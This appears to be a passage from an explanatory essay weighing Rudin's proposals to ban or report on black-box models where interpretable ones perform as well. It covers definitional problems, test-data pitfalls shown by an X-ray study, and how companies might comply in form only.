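European and American law mostly requires explanations, records and evidence of performance. Rudin's two proposals would also regulate the choice of model. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The company would have to show that no such model exists, and selling a black box despite an equally good readable model could count as a form of false advertising. The milder proposal would only require companies to report how accurate readable methods are.

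The stronger rule would be hard to apply because nobody can prove that no good readable model exists. Even CORELS's certificate covers only rule lists, so it cannot rule out a good scoring system or additive model. If a regulator demanded proof, companies could never use a black box for those decisions. If it accepted a reasonable search instead, it would have to specify how many methods a company must try and how much effort to put into each.

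The regulator would also have to define "equally well" by choosing a measure of performance and a margin. A company could then avoid the rule by making its black box outperform the readable model by slightly more than that margin. If the readable model had the same overall accuracy as the black box but missed more heart attacks among women, requiring a hospital to use it would be hard to defend.

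The X-ray study shows a less obvious problem with the rule. Suppose somebody had built a readable model that used only the lung area of each image and had an AUC of 0.82 everywhere. On the pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the black box had a higher AUC, 0.931, so the rule would have allowed the hospital to use it. In Indiana, the readable model would have been slightly better. The black box would have qualified for the exemption because of the same fault that makes it unsafe. Any rule that compares models is only as reliable as the test data, so regulators would need to require test data from places where neither model was trained.

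Regulators would have to define "readable" too. Otherwise, a company might comply by replacing its neural network with an equally unreadable decision tree of 5,000 branches. The ICO lists eleven types of model as broadly interpretable, including linear regression and decision trees, but notes that the interpretability of some depends on the number of features.

The milder rule avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to decide whether two models are equal. Rudin also expects it to change behaviour, since companies would have to try readable methods and would risk criticism if they did so carelessly. ICO reports that banks and insurers increasingly train black-box "challenger" models alongside the readable models they use for customers, partly to compare the two. A bank that considered switching to the challenger could publish the comparison it already has with little extra work.

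A company could still comply by testing one weak readable model. Outsiders could expose this only if they had the data to build a better one, but lenders and hospitals often cannot release records about individuals. A regulator could solve this by letting approved researchers work with the data under supervision, or by holding back its own test set.

Either rule would change little for images and language at present. The stronger rule would not apply where no readable model performs as well, and the milder one would produce reports of a large gap that everyone already expects. The rules would matter most for loans, parole and other decisions based on tables of data, where a readable model is often close enough in accuracy that the result would depend on the margin the regulator chose.
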